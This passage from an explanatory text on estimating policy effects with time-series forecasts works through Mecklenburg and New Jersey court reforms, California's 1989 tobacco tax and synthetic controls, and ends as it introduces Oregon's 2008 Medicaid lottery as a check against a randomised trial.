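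This gives a single path. To estimate how far the series might have differed from it, Miratrix's program adds a random shock to the first month's forecast and uses the result to forecast the second month, where it adds another shock. A high first month therefore tends to raise the second. Before each run, the program draws a new set of coefficients, because 29 months of data can't determine them exactly. After 10,000 runs, the middle 95% of the simulated values for a month form its prediction interval.

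For the first four months, the observed rates stayed within the range of the simulations. They fell below it in months 5 and 6, then mostly levelled off at around 50%. MDRC's *Using Simulation to Analyze Interrupted Time Series* notes that the county gave court staff further training after the launch, which could explain the delay. Because the rate was already falling before the reform, Miratrix could not rule out that it would have reached the same level within about two years even without the change.

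Redcross and colleagues did not report statistical significance for Mecklenburg because outcomes there had varied so much before the reform that the researchers doubted the forecasts' accuracy. New Jersey had three times as many months of pre-reform data, and its patterns were steadier.

### How fast the error grows

Suppose the analyst knows the trend and φ exactly, and each monthly shock has standard deviation s. The forecast error h months ahead is then the latest shock plus what remains of the earlier ones:

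error(h) = w(T+h) + φ·w(T+h−1) + … + φ^(h−1)·w(T+1)

The shocks are independent, so their variances add up. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (1999), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, give the general rule, which is to multiply s² by the sum of the squared weights. For an AR(1) process the weights are 1, φ, φ² and so on, and the sum is

variance(h) = s²·(1 − φ^(2h)) / (1 − φ²)

As h grows, φ^(2h) shrinks towards zero and the variance levels off at s²/(1 − φ²). Old shocks fade as new ones arrive, so the series stays close to its trend. If φ = 1, shocks never fade and the series is a random walk. Every weight is then 1, so the variance is h·s², which grows without limit.

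A fitted straight line adds another kind of error. If the monthly deviations are independent with standard deviation s, the error variance is

s²·(1 + 1/n + d²/S)

where n is the number of months in the training window, d is the distance in months from the middle of the window to the forecast date, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the window's own months from its middle. A small mistake in the slope tilts the line around the middle of the window, so its effect grows with distance. The table gives the standard deviation of the error when s = 2, using Mecklenburg's 29 months for the straight line.

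| Months ahead | Random walk | AR(1), φ = 0.8 | Fitted line, independent months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The choice between the AR(1) model and the random walk hardly matters one month ahead, but at twelve months the random walk's interval is about twice as wide. A short training window often has too little data to show which model is right. With 29 months of data and a true φ of 0.8, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.11 for the estimate of φ, so the random walk's value of 1 is within two standard errors of the true value.

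Some analysts use h·s² to approximate the error variance for any series. Chatfield warns against this in *Prediction Intervals* (1998) because the formula holds only for a random walk. For an AR(1) process with φ = 0.8, it makes the twelve-month interval twice as wide as it should be. It can also make intervals far too narrow. If the monthly *change* is itself a random walk, the standard deviation of the twelve-month error is 51, rather than the 6.9 the formula gives.

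In the New Jersey model, deviations from the seasonal pattern had a standard deviation of about 192 warrant arrests. With φ = 0.69, that implies a standard forecast error of about 139 arrests one month ahead and 192 at 13 months, where the 95% interval is about ±376. The estimated fall of roughly 1,600 arrests is more than four times that margin, though the interval leaves out uncertainty about the coefficients. When Miratrix dropped the seasonal terms, the estimate of φ rose to 0.77, because neighbouring months share a season and so look persistent. The prediction intervals also became much wider.

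Many analysts fit a straight line and treat each month's deviation as independent. Miratrix objects that this makes the standard errors too small. Under that assumption, six high months at the end of a training window are six separate signs of a rising trend, although one slowly fading shock could have produced them all. In a long window, the true variance of the slope is about (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times the variance calculated by assuming independence. For φ = 0.8, this ratio is 9, so the true standard error is three times the reported one. For New Jersey's φ of 0.69, the true standard error is about 2.3 times the reported one.

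Assuming that monthly deviations are independent does more harm when the analyst averages or adds up several months than when estimating the scatter in a single distant month, where the spread of past deviations already includes the effect of persistence.

The forecast error also depends on how many months of data the line is fitted to. If the deviations from the line are independent, uncertainty about the line increases the error 18 months ahead by 24% with 29 months of data and by 4% with New Jersey's 90. Chatfield says uncertainty about coefficients can matter in samples of fewer than about 50 observations, especially when the model has many coefficients and the horizon is long.

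Pascual and colleagues point out that standard textbook intervals leave out this uncertainty. Their method resembles Miratrix's simulation but doesn't assume that shocks follow a normal distribution. They build artificial histories by drawing from the model's past errors, refit the model to each history, and forecast from the last real observations. In very short series, either method can produce a φ above 1, and the simulated path then moves further and further from the trend. Miratrix advises treating the resulting very wide intervals as a sign that the model fits badly.

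### Recursive and direct forecasts

The Mecklenburg forecast is recursive, meaning that one model forecasts a single month ahead and the analyst feeds each prediction back in to get the next. A direct forecast instead uses a separate model for each horizon. For example, a direct twelve-month model relates each month's figure to the one twelve months earlier.

Recursion can compound a small mistake in the model. Suppose the true persistence of deviations is φ = 0.95 but the analyst estimates 0.90. Forecasts for the next month will be only slightly off. After twelve months, a deviation of 10 at the forecast origin should shrink to 5.4, but the recursive forecast puts it at 2.8.

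A direct model avoids this mistake because it estimates the twelve-month relationship from the data, but it has fewer pairs of months to use. Mecklenburg's 29 months contain 28 pairs of neighbouring months but only 17 pairs a year apart. New Jersey's 90 months contain 78 pairs a year apart, but these overlap, so they give less information than 78 separate cases would.

Forecasters often sum up the choice by saying that recursive forecasts have more bias and direct forecasts more variance. Green and colleagues dispute this as a general rule. In *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025), they start with a linear model that uses the last two values:

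y(t+1) = b1·y(t) + b2·y(t−1)

Applying it twice gives the two-step forecast:

y(t+2) = (b1² + b2)·y(t) + b1·b2·y(t−1)

They prove that for any pair of two-step coefficients, some values of b1 and b2 will produce it. A recursive linear model can therefore represent any two-step forecast that a direct one can. Some bias remains, because an analyst who chooses b1 and b2 to forecast one month ahead may miss the pair that forecasts best two months ahead.

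Green and colleagues also trained small neural networks on a standard forecasting dataset. Over 50 runs, the recursive networks had lower average error than the direct ones but varied more from run to run, the reverse of the usual rule. These networks forecast only two steps ahead, so the result may not extend to a year or more. In simulations, direct forecasts tended to do better when most of the noise came from measurement rather than the process.

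Recursion is also useful for estimating effects because each simulated run is a complete path, and the analyst can use the runs to calculate an interval for any average or total. Twelve direct models give twelve forecasts but don't show how their errors are correlated.

### Why one-step forecasts hide a lasting effect

Forecasting only one month ahead from the latest observations would keep the error from growing, but if the reform had a lasting effect, the forecasts would include part of it.

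Suppose a series would have stayed at 100 without the event, its deviations follow an AR(1) process with φ = 0.8, and the event lowers it permanently to 90. With no other shocks, the two kinds of forecast give these results:

| Month after the event | Observed | One-step forecast | One-step gap | Multi-step forecast | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100 | −10 | 100 | −10 |
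| 2 | 90 | 92 | −2 | 100 | −10 |
| 3 | 90 | 92 | −2 | 100 | −10 |

In the second month, the one-step model treats the drop of 10 as an ordinary deviation and carries 80% of it forward, so it forecasts 92. The actual value is only 2 lower, and the gap stays at 2 for as long as the effect lasts. Over twelve months the one-step gaps add up to −32, while the true total is −120. An analyst who looked only at the one-step gaps would conclude that the event caused a brief shock, after which the series almost returned to normal.

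The one-step gap is the current effect minus φ times the previous month's effect, plus any new shock. The distortion is therefore worse in more persistent series. After the first month, the gap would include 74% of a lasting effect with Mecklenburg's φ of 0.26, 31% with New Jersey's 0.69, and none in a random walk.

One-step gaps are still useful for finding when a series changed, since a sudden break stands out in the month it happens. An analyst who knows φ can also recover the full effect by adding back what the forecast absorbed:

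estimated effect(t) = one-step gap(t) + φ·estimated effect(t−1)

In the second month this gives −2 + 0.8 × (−10) = −10, the same as the multi-step estimate. The calculation also carries each month's forecast error into the next, so recovering the effect brings back the uncertainty too.

*Time Series Treatment Effects Analysis with Always-Missing Controls* (Shu, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the multi-step version to explain how to estimate the effect of Christmas on shop sales, starting from the last day before the holiday period.

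### One month, a whole year and a yearly total

A 95% interval for July is meant to contain July's no-event value 95% of the time, but the chance that all twelve intervals on a chart contain their values is lower. If the errors were independent, there would be a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) of at least one value falling outside its interval. Persistent errors lower this figure because the misses tend to occur together, but Chatfield notes that it remains well above 5%. A single month's observed value outside its interval is therefore weak evidence of an effect, especially if the analyst did not choose that month in advance.

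A simple correction is to widen all twelve intervals from 1.96 to 2.87 standard errors on either side, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% if the errors are normally distributed. An analyst with simulated paths can be more exact by widening the whole band until 95% of complete paths stay inside it.

Checking months one by one can also miss a modest effect that lasts, because no single month stands out from the scatter. Miratrix therefore recommends testing an average over several months, whose uncertainty depends on how the monthly errors move together. For a random walk, the first month's shock affects all twelve months, the second month's shock affects eleven, and so on. The variance of the error in the twelve-month average is

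(s²/144)·(12² + 11² + … + 1²) = (s²/144)·650

With s = 2, the standard deviation is 4.25. This is less than the 6.9 for the twelfth month alone, because the average includes early months with small errors. The table compares the 4.25 with the results of two common shortcuts.

| Method for the twelve-month average | Random walk | AR(1), φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the monthly errors as independent | 1.47 | 0.89 |
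| Account for shared shocks | 4.25 | 2.09 |
| Average the monthly standard errors | 4.87 | 3.05 |

If the estimated average effect were −5 and the series were a random walk, the correct 95% interval would run from about −13 to +3. Treating the errors as independent would give an interval of −8 to −2, which would look like strong evidence of an effect. Averaging the monthly standard errors is equivalent to averaging the upper and lower ends of the monthly intervals. This makes the interval too wide because it treats the errors as perfectly correlated across months.

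The cumulative effect over the year is twelve times the average, so its standard deviation is also twelve times as large, or 51 for the random walk. Its percentage uncertainty is the same as the average's.

Simulation makes these formulas unnecessary. For Mecklenburg, Miratrix averaged each simulated path over the first 18 months. The middle 95% of these averages ran from 55% to 64%, and the central forecast was 59%. The observed average was 52%, so the estimated effect is −7 percentage points, with an interval from −12 to −3. Most of the first four months showed nothing unusual individually, but the 18-month average gives fairly clear evidence of a change.

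The estimated effect depends on which months are averaged. Over months 6 to 18, the observed average was 49%, and the interval for the effect ran from −15 to −5. Miratrix says the analyst should ideally choose this range before seeing the results. Leaving out the early months after seeing that they showed little change makes the effect look larger.

The same applies to smoothing, which replaces each month's value with a local average. The analyst must smooth every simulated path exactly as they smooth the observed series, and should smooth the months before and after the reform separately so that no average mixes the two. Anderson and colleagues smoothed their July 2017 estimates, so each one reflects the average effect over roughly months 5 to 7.

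### Measuring the error with placebo dates

The formulas for error growth are reliable only if the model behind them is. An analyst can check them by pretending that the event happened at an earlier date, called a placebo date. No event happened then, so the true effect is zero and the whole gap between the observed value and the forecast is forecast error.

Chatfield describes a version of this procedure that Williams and Goodman developed in 1971 to forecast numbers of business telephone lines. They fitted a model to the first part of a series and forecast the rest, then added the next observation, refitted the model and forecast again. The errors were not normally distributed, so Williams and Goodman set their prediction intervals from the percentiles of the observed errors, with promising results.

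To check an estimate 13 months after the forecast origin, the analyst needs placebo forecasts that also reach 13 months ahead, because errors from one-month forecasts give no direct evidence about errors at the longer horizon. If New Jersey's analysts required at least 48 months of data to fit the model, their 90 months of data would allow 30 placebo forecasts, with origins from month 48 to month 77. They could then check whether the gap after the reform was larger than nearly all of the 30 placebo gaps.

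These 30 errors contain less information than 30 independent tests would, because neighbouring forecasts cover almost the same months and share most of their shocks. Only three non-overlapping 13-month stretches fit in the 42 months after month 48. Chatfield warns that error estimates for long horizons are unreliable in short series and may fall as the horizon grows, and suggests smoothing them across neighbouring horizons. In Mecklenburg, an 18-month placebo forecast would leave at most 11 months to fit the model, too few for a useful test.

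The analyst must refit the model at each placebo date using only earlier data, because a model's errors on data it has already fitted tend to be smaller than its errors on new data. Chatfield and a colleague fitted neural networks to a well-known series of airline figures and found that one-step errors on new data typically had about twice the standard deviation of errors on the fitted data. The ratio was higher for more complicated networks.

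Placebo tests detect several faults that formulas miss, such as a wrong value of φ, a trend that often changes slope, or shocks with occasional extreme values. They can't detect a change that begins after the last placebo period. Suppose monthly shocks had a standard deviation of 2 throughout the training window, and placebo tests suggested that a one-month 95% interval of ±3.9 was sound. If the standard deviation then rose to 4 for reasons unrelated to the event, that interval would contain the no-event value only about 67% of the time, and the false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 33%.

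Anderson and colleagues report that similar policy changes had occurred in New Jersey in the years before the reform, and that arrest patterns stayed stable through them. This makes a break in 2017 unrelated to the reform less likely, but doesn't rule one out.

Chatfield describes how the statistician David Draper compared ten economic models that used data up to 1980 to forecast the price of oil in 1990. Their forecasts often differed greatly, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that uncertainty about what would happen if the chosen model was correct made up only about 20% of the total uncertainty, but intervals usually include only that part.

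## California's tobacco tax of 1989: different models, different effects

In November 1988, California's voters passed Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on each pack of cigarettes from January 1989. The revenue paid for health programmes, anti-smoking education and an advertising campaign, and many towns then banned smoking in restaurants and workplaces. Any estimate therefore covers the combined effect of these changes, not just the higher price. Analysts have applied many methods to the same short series of cigarette sales, and their estimates range from a fall of 28 packs per person a year to a rise of 4 or 5.

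*Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) used cigarette sales figures from tax receipts for 1970 to 2000. Californians bought 127.1 packs per person in 1975, 120.2 in 1980 and 90.1 in 1988. *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy using R* (Mendez) gives 82.4 packs for 1989, 41.6 for 2000 and an average of 60.4 over those twelve years. Sales had peaked in the late 1970s, so some of the later fall would have happened without the tax.

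The estimated effect depends on how fast sales would have kept falling without the tax. Suppose they would have fallen by the same number of packs each year from their 1988 figure of 90.1. The years 1989 to 2000 are on average 6.5 years after 1988, so average sales without the tax would have been 90.1 minus 6.5 times the yearly fall.

| Yearly fall without the tax | Average no-event sales, 1989–2000 | Estimated effect |
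|---|---|---|
| 1.8 packs | 78.4 | −18 |
| 3.8 packs | 65.4 | −5 |
| 4.6 packs | 60.2 | about 0 |
| 5.3 packs | 55.7 | +5 |

Between 1980 and 1988, sales fell by about 3.8 packs a year. If sales would have kept falling at that pace without the tax, the tax lowered them by about 5 packs. If they would have fallen just one pack a year faster, the tax had no effect.

### Three forecasts from California's own past

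The simplest forecast is a straight line. An online textbook by QuaRCS Lab fitted one to California's sales for 1970–88 and found a slope of −1.78 packs a year. Extending the line to 2000 gives an average estimated effect of −28.3 packs. The line fits poorly because a single slope has to cover both the years before the peak and the steep decline after it. In 1988 the line was already about 10 packs too high, so roughly a third of the estimated effect predates the tax. Lowering the line to pass through the 1988 figure reduces the estimate to about −18 packs.

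Exponential smoothing gives recent years more weight. bookdown's *Chapter 4 Exponential Smoothing* defines it as a weighted average of past observations, with weights that decay exponentially as the observations get older. Holt's method, a version for series with a trend but no seasons, updates a level and a trend each year:

level(t) = α·y(t) + (1 − α)·[level(t−1) + trend(t−1)]

trend(t) = β·[level(t) − level(t−1)] + (1 − β)·trend(t−1)

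f(T+h) = level(T) + h·trend(T)

The settings α and β, between 0 and 1, control how quickly the level and the trend respond to new data. Suppose α is 0.8, β is 0.5, the level for 1987 is 97 packs and the trend is −3. The forecast for 1988 is 94 packs. The actual figure was 90.1, so the new level is 0.8 × 90.1 + 0.2 × 94, or 90.9. The level has fallen by 6.1, so the new trend is 0.5 × (−6.1) + 0.5 × (−3), or about −4.6. The forecast for later years starts from 90.9 and falls by 4.6 packs every year, reaching 36 packs in 2000.

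An ARIMA model has three settings, written (p, d, q). The analyst first replaces the series with its year-to-year changes and does this d times. The model then predicts the next value of the resulting series from the last p values and the last q forecast errors. For California's sales, QuaRCS Lab reports that automatic selection typically chooses ARIMA(1,2,0), which uses the latest change in the yearly change to predict the next one.

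Suppose sales in three successive years are 100, 97 and 90 packs. The yearly changes are −3 and −7, so the change in the change is −4. If the model's coefficient φ is −0.5, the predicted next change in the change is −0.5 × (−4) = +2. The next yearly change is therefore −7 + 2 = −5, which gives a forecast of 85 packs. Repeating the calculation gives 79 and then 73.5, and the decline settles at about 5.7 packs a year and continues at that rate indefinitely.

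Mendez reports that the ARIMA(1,2,0) forecast gives an average estimated effect of +4.5 packs for California. The forecast must therefore average about 55.9 packs. Sales would have that average if they fell by 5.3 packs a year from 1988, which is three times the slope of the straight line.

Linden (2018), in *Using forecast modelling to evaluate treatment effects in single‐group interrupted time series*, compared California's cigarette sales after the tax with forecasts from different models. Holt's method (which Linden calls non-seasonal Holt-Winters) fitted the years before the tax best, an ARIMA model fitted almost as well, and linear regression fitted poorly. Sales after 1988 were below the regression's forecast, which suggests that the tax reduced sales, but above the forecasts of the two better-fitting models, which suggests that it did not.

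The positive ARIMA estimate is too imprecise to show that the anti-smoking programme increased smoking, though QuaRCS Lab reads it that way and dismisses it as plainly wrong. If φ were −0.6 and each year's shock had a standard deviation of 2 packs, the error in the twelve-year average would have a standard deviation of about 15 packs. The 95% interval would run from about −25 to +34 packs, which includes both a large fall in sales and no effect.

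### Why a close fit does not settle the matter

Measures of fit usually reflect how well a model predicts one year ahead, but estimating the tax's effect requires forecasts up to twelve years ahead. A small difference in trend hardly changes the fit but greatly changes the estimate. The table repeats the example of Holt's method with three values of β.

| β | Trend after 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Forecast for 2000 | Average estimated effect |
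|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −3.6 | 87.3 | 47.4 | −6.9 |
| 0.5 | −4.6 | 86.3 | 36.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.8 | −5.5 | 85.4 | 24.9 | +5.2 |

The three forecasts differ by at most two packs for 1989 but by more than 22 packs for 2000, and the estimated effect changes sign. With 19 years of data, an analyst can't reliably tell which β is right.

The analyst must also decide whether the trend should last. In the damped version of Holt's method, each future year's change is a fixed fraction of the one before. With β at 0.5 and a fraction of 0.9, the forecast for 2000 is 61 packs instead of 36, and the average estimated effect is −11.5 instead of −0.8. Damping changes the 1989 forecast by less than half a pack.

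Automatic selection does not avoid this problem. The ARIMA program chose its model with the corrected Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. QuaRCS Lab warns that in such a short series, this score can favour a model that has picked up a recent but temporary acceleration. A placebo date would test the forecasts over the right horizon of twelve years, but a placebo forecast ending in 1988 would have to start from 1976. That would leave seven years of data for fitting the model, all from before the decline had properly begun.

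Linden recommends forecasting with models that fit the earlier data accurately. This criterion is a good reason to reject the straight line, which was wrong by 10 packs even before the tax. It does not help choose among models that all fit well, because they differ in what they assume about the years after 1988. California's earlier sales contain no evidence about whether the decline of the 1980s was about to slow.

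### A no-event path built from other states

If smoking was falling across the country for reasons unrelated to Proposition 99, cigarette sales in states without such a programme show how that decline developed after 1988. The analyst can then assume that California's sales would have continued to move with those of the chosen states, rather than that California's own trend would have continued. The forecast can use the other states' later sales as long as the Californian tax did not affect them.

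No single state closely matches California. Mendez compared it with Nevada alone, using difference-in-differences to subtract Nevada's change in cigarette sales from California's, and estimated an effect of −5.7 packs. But Nevadans bought far more cigarettes than Californians, so the same percentage fall means a larger drop in packs there. The rest of the country is also a poor match, since its sales were about 27% higher than California's in 1988 and had followed a different path.

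Abadie and colleagues therefore used a synthetic control, a weighted average of several states that resembles California before the tax. For example, if one state sold 60 packs per person and another 130, weights of 4/7 and 3/7 would produce 90. Many mixes can match one year, so the method asks for a match on several characteristics at once. It chooses the weights w(j) that minimise

sum over characteristics k of v(k)·[X(California, k) − sum over states j of w(j)·X(j, k)]²

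The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The characteristics were the price of cigarettes, income, the share of people aged 15 to 24, beer consumption, and cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988. The numbers v(k) set how much each characteristic counts. Abadie and colleagues chose these numbers so that the resulting mix followed California's cigarette sales for 1970–88 as closely as possible.

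They first removed four states that had started large tobacco-control programmes, seven that had raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents, and the District of Columbia. Of the remaining 38 states, only five received any weight: Utah (33.4%), Nevada (23.4%), Montana (19.9%), Colorado (16.4%) and Connecticut (6.9%). Cigarette sales in this weighted mix were 91.6 packs per person in 1988, close to California's 90.1, while the average of all 38 states was 114.2.

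A simple model explains why matching the past should help with the future. Suppose each state's sales without a programme are

y0(i, t) = δ(t) + θ(t)·Z(i) + λ(t)·μ(i) + ε(i, t)

Here δ(t) is a shock that affects all states equally, Z(i) is a state's measured characteristics, and ε(i, t) is chance variation. The term μ(i) covers unmeasured characteristics that make some states respond more strongly than others to a common shock λ(t). If a national health scare cuts sales by 10 packs where μ is 1 and by 20 where μ is 2, sales in a mix of these states with an average μ of 1.3 fall by 13. This matches the fall in California if its own μ is also 1.3.

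Nobody observes μ, but Abadie and colleagues show that under this model, a mix can match California's sales over many years only if its μ is close to California's. The remaining bias shrinks as the number of years before the tax grows. Over a short training window, a mix can match California's sales by chance even if its μ is different.

The rule against negative weights keeps the mix within the range of real states. In *ARCO*, Carvalho, Masini and Medeiros drop this rule and regress the affected series on the others with no restriction on the coefficients. With 38 states and 19 years, ordinary regression could match California's past perfectly and still forecast badly, so they use the LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero.

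Abadie and colleagues use a synthetic control to estimate that Proposition 99 lowered cigarette sales by almost 20 packs per person a year on average, or about 25%, and by 26 packs in 2000. The table compares Mendez's estimates, which all use the same dataset.

| Method | Source of the no-event path | Average estimated effect, 1989–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | California, 1970–88 | −28.3 |
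| ARIMA(1,2,0) | California, 1970–88 | +4.5 |
| Difference-in-differences | Nevada | −5.7 |
| Bayesian model with control series | California's past and other states | −12.8 |
| Synthetic control | Five other states | −18.9 |

The methods agree less than Mendez suggests in concluding that five of six show a fall of 13 to 20 packs. One of the five estimates, −20.1, measures only the initial drop in a regression with separate straight lines before and after 1989. In that regression, sales fall by a further 1.49 packs in each later year, so the average effect is −20.1 − 5.5 × 1.49, or −28.3. This matches the straight-line forecast because both extend the same badly fitting line. The estimates of −12.8 and −18.9 both rely on other states' sales, so they are not independent of each other. The Bayesian model's 95% interval, from −32 to +5.7, includes zero.

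The synthetic control helps explain why the better-fitting forecasts found no effect. Sales in the five-state mix fell by about 3.6 packs a year between 1980 and 1988, almost as fast as California's. If California's 41.6 packs in 2000 were 26 below the mix, the mix sold about 68 packs that year, so its decline had slowed to about 2 packs a year. Extending the mix's 1980s trend would have given a forecast of 48 packs for 2000, about 19 too few, although these states had no large programme. The same extrapolation for California was probably also too low, which would hide an effect of the tax.

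The estimate depends little on the exact mix of states. When Cameron (2023) averaged the characteristics over different years, Montana dropped out and Colorado's weight rose to 28.5%. With these weights, the estimated effect grew from −7.9 packs in 1989 to −24.3 in 2000 and averaged −17.8.

### Placebo runs on other states

A synthetic control has no usual standard error, because the sales figures cover everyone and the uncertainty is about whether the mix of states would have kept matching California. To measure this uncertainty, Abadie and colleagues ran a placebo test on places instead of dates. They pretended that each of the 38 other states had passed the programme in 1988, built a synthetic version of that state, and calculated the programme's apparent effect there.

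Some states have no good match. New Hampshire had the highest sales in the group every year before 1989, so no average of the other states could match it. Kentucky also fitted poorly, and in Cameron's version it has an apparent rise of 40 packs in 1990 with no programme to explain it. Such gaps are little help in judging a state that fitted well, so Abadie and colleagues repeated the comparison without the worst-fitting states. Among the 19 states whose mean squared error before the tax was at most twice California's, none had a fall as large as California's.

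They also divided each state's mean squared gap after 1988 by its mean squared gap before. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of the 39 states. If the programme had been assigned to a state at random, the probability of its going to the one with the highest ratio would be 1/39, or 0.026.

This result depends on adjusting for how closely each state's forecast fit before the tax. In Cameron's version, between three and eight of the 38 placebo states, depending on the year, had a raw gap at least as large as California's. When each state's gap was divided by its error before the tax, at most one did in any year. The adjustment is reasonable because it stops badly matched states from dominating the comparison, but part of a very close fit may be luck.

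The placebo ratios also show how poorly the earlier fit predicts later errors. Mendez, in *Synthetic Control in Stata*, reports ratios of 80 for Georgia, 79 for Virginia and 71 for Missouri. A ratio of 80 means that Georgia's typical gap was about nine times as large after 1988 as before, although Georgia had no comparable programme. An analyst who judged California's result only against the small errors before the tax would greatly overstate the certainty of the effect.

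California's voters chose the programme, so it was not assigned at random either. A state that votes for an anti-smoking tax may already be turning against smoking faster than other states, and placebo tests on states that held no such vote can't rule this out.

### When the event reaches the control states

A synthetic control assumes that Proposition 99 left the other states alone. If it changed sales in state j by s(j) packs, the error enters the estimate in proportion to that state's weight:

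estimated effect = true effect − sum over states j of w(j)·s(j) + other error

If anti-smoking attitudes had spread from California and lowered Utah's sales by 3 packs, the estimated fall would be too small by about 1 pack (Utah's weight of 0.334 × 3). If Californians had bought cigarettes across the border and raised Nevada's sales by 5 packs, the estimate would be too large by about 1.2 packs. Those purchases would also lower California's recorded sales without anyone smoking less.

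Tobacco companies may have moved advertising money from other states to California, which would make the estimated fall in cigarette sales too small. Cross-border buying and smuggling could make it too large. Abadie and colleagues consider both possibilities. They cite evidence that cross-border buying was low because cheaper cigarettes were far away for most Californians, and argue that only a massive rise in smuggling could explain an effect this large.

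Control states can also adopt similar policies. Fichtenberg and Glantz (2000) predicted California's sales from those of the rest of the country and estimated a fall of 14 packs by 1997. Abadie and colleagues estimated a fall of 24 packs by the same year. They attribute part of the difference to states such as Massachusetts and Florida, whose own programmes lowered the sales that Fichtenberg and Glantz used for comparison.

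*The use of controls in interrupted time series studies of public health* (2018) recommends listing the likely concurrent events in advance and checking whether each control would rule them out or add a new bias. One of two price rises at the end of the Californian series came in November 1998, when a legal settlement led tobacco companies to raise prices by 45 cents across the country. Prices rose in the control states too, so the synthetic control includes the effect of this rise in its estimate of sales without Proposition 99. A forecast made from California's sales up to 1988 would leave it out and wrongly attribute its effect to Proposition 99.

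The other increase applied only in California, where Proposition 10 added another 50 cents to the state's tax in January 1999. Neither approach can separate the effect of this increase from that of the 1989 tax. Ending the analysis in 1998 avoids the problem, and Cameron's yearly estimates then average −16.4 packs.

### Which effects each approach can identify

A forecast from a state's own past needs no unaffected neighbour, but it misses any new shock that affects every state. A comparison with control states accounts for such shocks, but only if the event has not affected the control states. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (July 2026) works out the consequences when a policy spills over to places that did not adopt it. An approach identifies an effect if, under its assumptions, enough data would reveal the effect's true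 value.

In the table, the total effect on adopters includes any spillovers they receive from each other. The direct effect is the effect of a place's own policy when spillovers from elsewhere stay the same.

| Spillovers | Comparison with controls | Forecast from own past |
|---|---|---|
| None | Effect on adopters | Effect on adopters |
| Some places, and the analyst knows which | Direct effect, total effect on adopters, spillovers, average over everyone | The same, except the direct effect |
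| Some places, but the analyst does not know which | None of these | Total effect on adopters, average over everyone |
| All places, to a known degree | Direct effect only | Total effect on adopters, spillovers, average over everyone |
| All places, to an unknown degree | None of these | Total effect on adopters, average spillover on non-adopters, average over everyone |

A forecast can't isolate the direct effect because the earlier data contain no period when a place received spillovers without having the policy. The other entries depend on the usual conditions for a counterfactual forecast. According to the paper, these conditions are more plausible over short horizons, and twelve years of cigarette sales is a long horizon.

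Identification also does not show how precise an estimate will be. In the paper's simulation, a policy applied to 200 of 3,109 American counties and spilled over into every bordering county. An analyst who looked for spillovers only within 30 kilometres missed most of the affected counties and used them as controls. The true average effect on the 200 counties was 5.45, and the comparison with controls underestimated it by 0.41 on average. Forecasts from a random forest, a machine-learning method, were only 0.09 too high on average.

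The forecasts were nearly unbiased, but they varied much more than the comparisons with contaminated controls. Combining bias and variation gives a typical error of about 0.57 for the forecasts and 0.42 for the biased comparisons. In each period, the simulation gave all counties the same random shock, which a comparison removes but a forecast does not. Larger spillovers or smaller common shocks could reverse the result.

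The paper's real example is police protection for Jewish and Muslim institutions in Buenos Aires after a terrorist attack in July 1994. Compared with blocks more than two blocks away, the protected blocks had 0.055 fewer car thefts per block in September. Forecasts from each block's own past gave a similar fall of 0.046. The same method gave increases of 0.030 in the distant blocks and 0.022 on average across all blocks. According to the paper, this suggests that thieves moved elsewhere and that the policy increased theft overall.

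That reading assumes the forecasts missed no common shock. The data began only in April, and if car theft rose throughout these neighbourhoods in August for some other reason, the forecasts would show the same pattern. A placebo test on July found little sign of trouble, but it could not detect a change that began a month later. Comparing protected blocks with distant ones would remove a general rise in theft, but it would also treat thefts the police had pushed into the distant blocks as part of the no-event path.

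## Oregon's Medicaid lottery of 2008: the forecast checked against a randomised trial

Analysts can't settle which estimate of the effect of California's tobacco tax is right, because nobody knows how many cigarettes Californians would have bought without it. In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives a programme, so the people left out (the control group) show roughly what would have happened to the others without it. An analyst can forecast the no-event path from the treated group's past alone, then measure the forecast's error against the control group. For Oregon's health insurance lottery, the forecast gave an effect in the wrong direction.

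### How a within-study comparison works

Wong and Steiner (2018), in *Designs of Empirical Evaluations of Nonexperimental Methods in Field Settings*, call this a within-study comparison, or design replication study. Baicker and Svoronos (2019), in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, set out the steps, which for a forecast are:

1. Run a randomised trial and compare the treated group with the control group.
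2. Put the control group aside and keep the treated group.
3. Estimate the effect again by extending the treated group's earlier trend.
4. Compare the two estimates.

Both estimates use the same treated people, outcome and dates, so a gap between them can't come from studying different populations. To measure how much the gap could vary by chance, Baicker and Svoronos drew 1,000 random resamples of each dataset, recalculated the gap each time, and used the spread of the results as the gap's standard error.

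The idea of checking such estimates against a randomised trial goes back to a 1986 study by the economist Robert LaLonde, which Imbens and Xu (2024) revisit in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. An American programme called National Supported Work gave people with very poor job prospects up to a year of training, and a trial estimated that it raised men's 1978 earnings by about $886. LaLonde replaced the trial's control group with people from national surveys, and many of the new estimates were large and negative. The men in the surveys had earned an average of $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, depending on the survey, against about $3,000 for the men in the trial, and adjusting for such differences did not reliably fix the comparison. Tests of how well each model fitted the data did not help identify the models whose estimates were closest to the trial's.

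### The lottery

Medicaid is public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. In 2008 Oregon opened a limited number of places to adults who did not qualify for its ordinary programme, and almost 90,000 people joined the waiting list. The state selected about 30,000 names in eight lottery drawings between March and September. Winners could enrol if they met conditions including six months without insurance and an income below the federal poverty level, then $10,400 a year for a single person.

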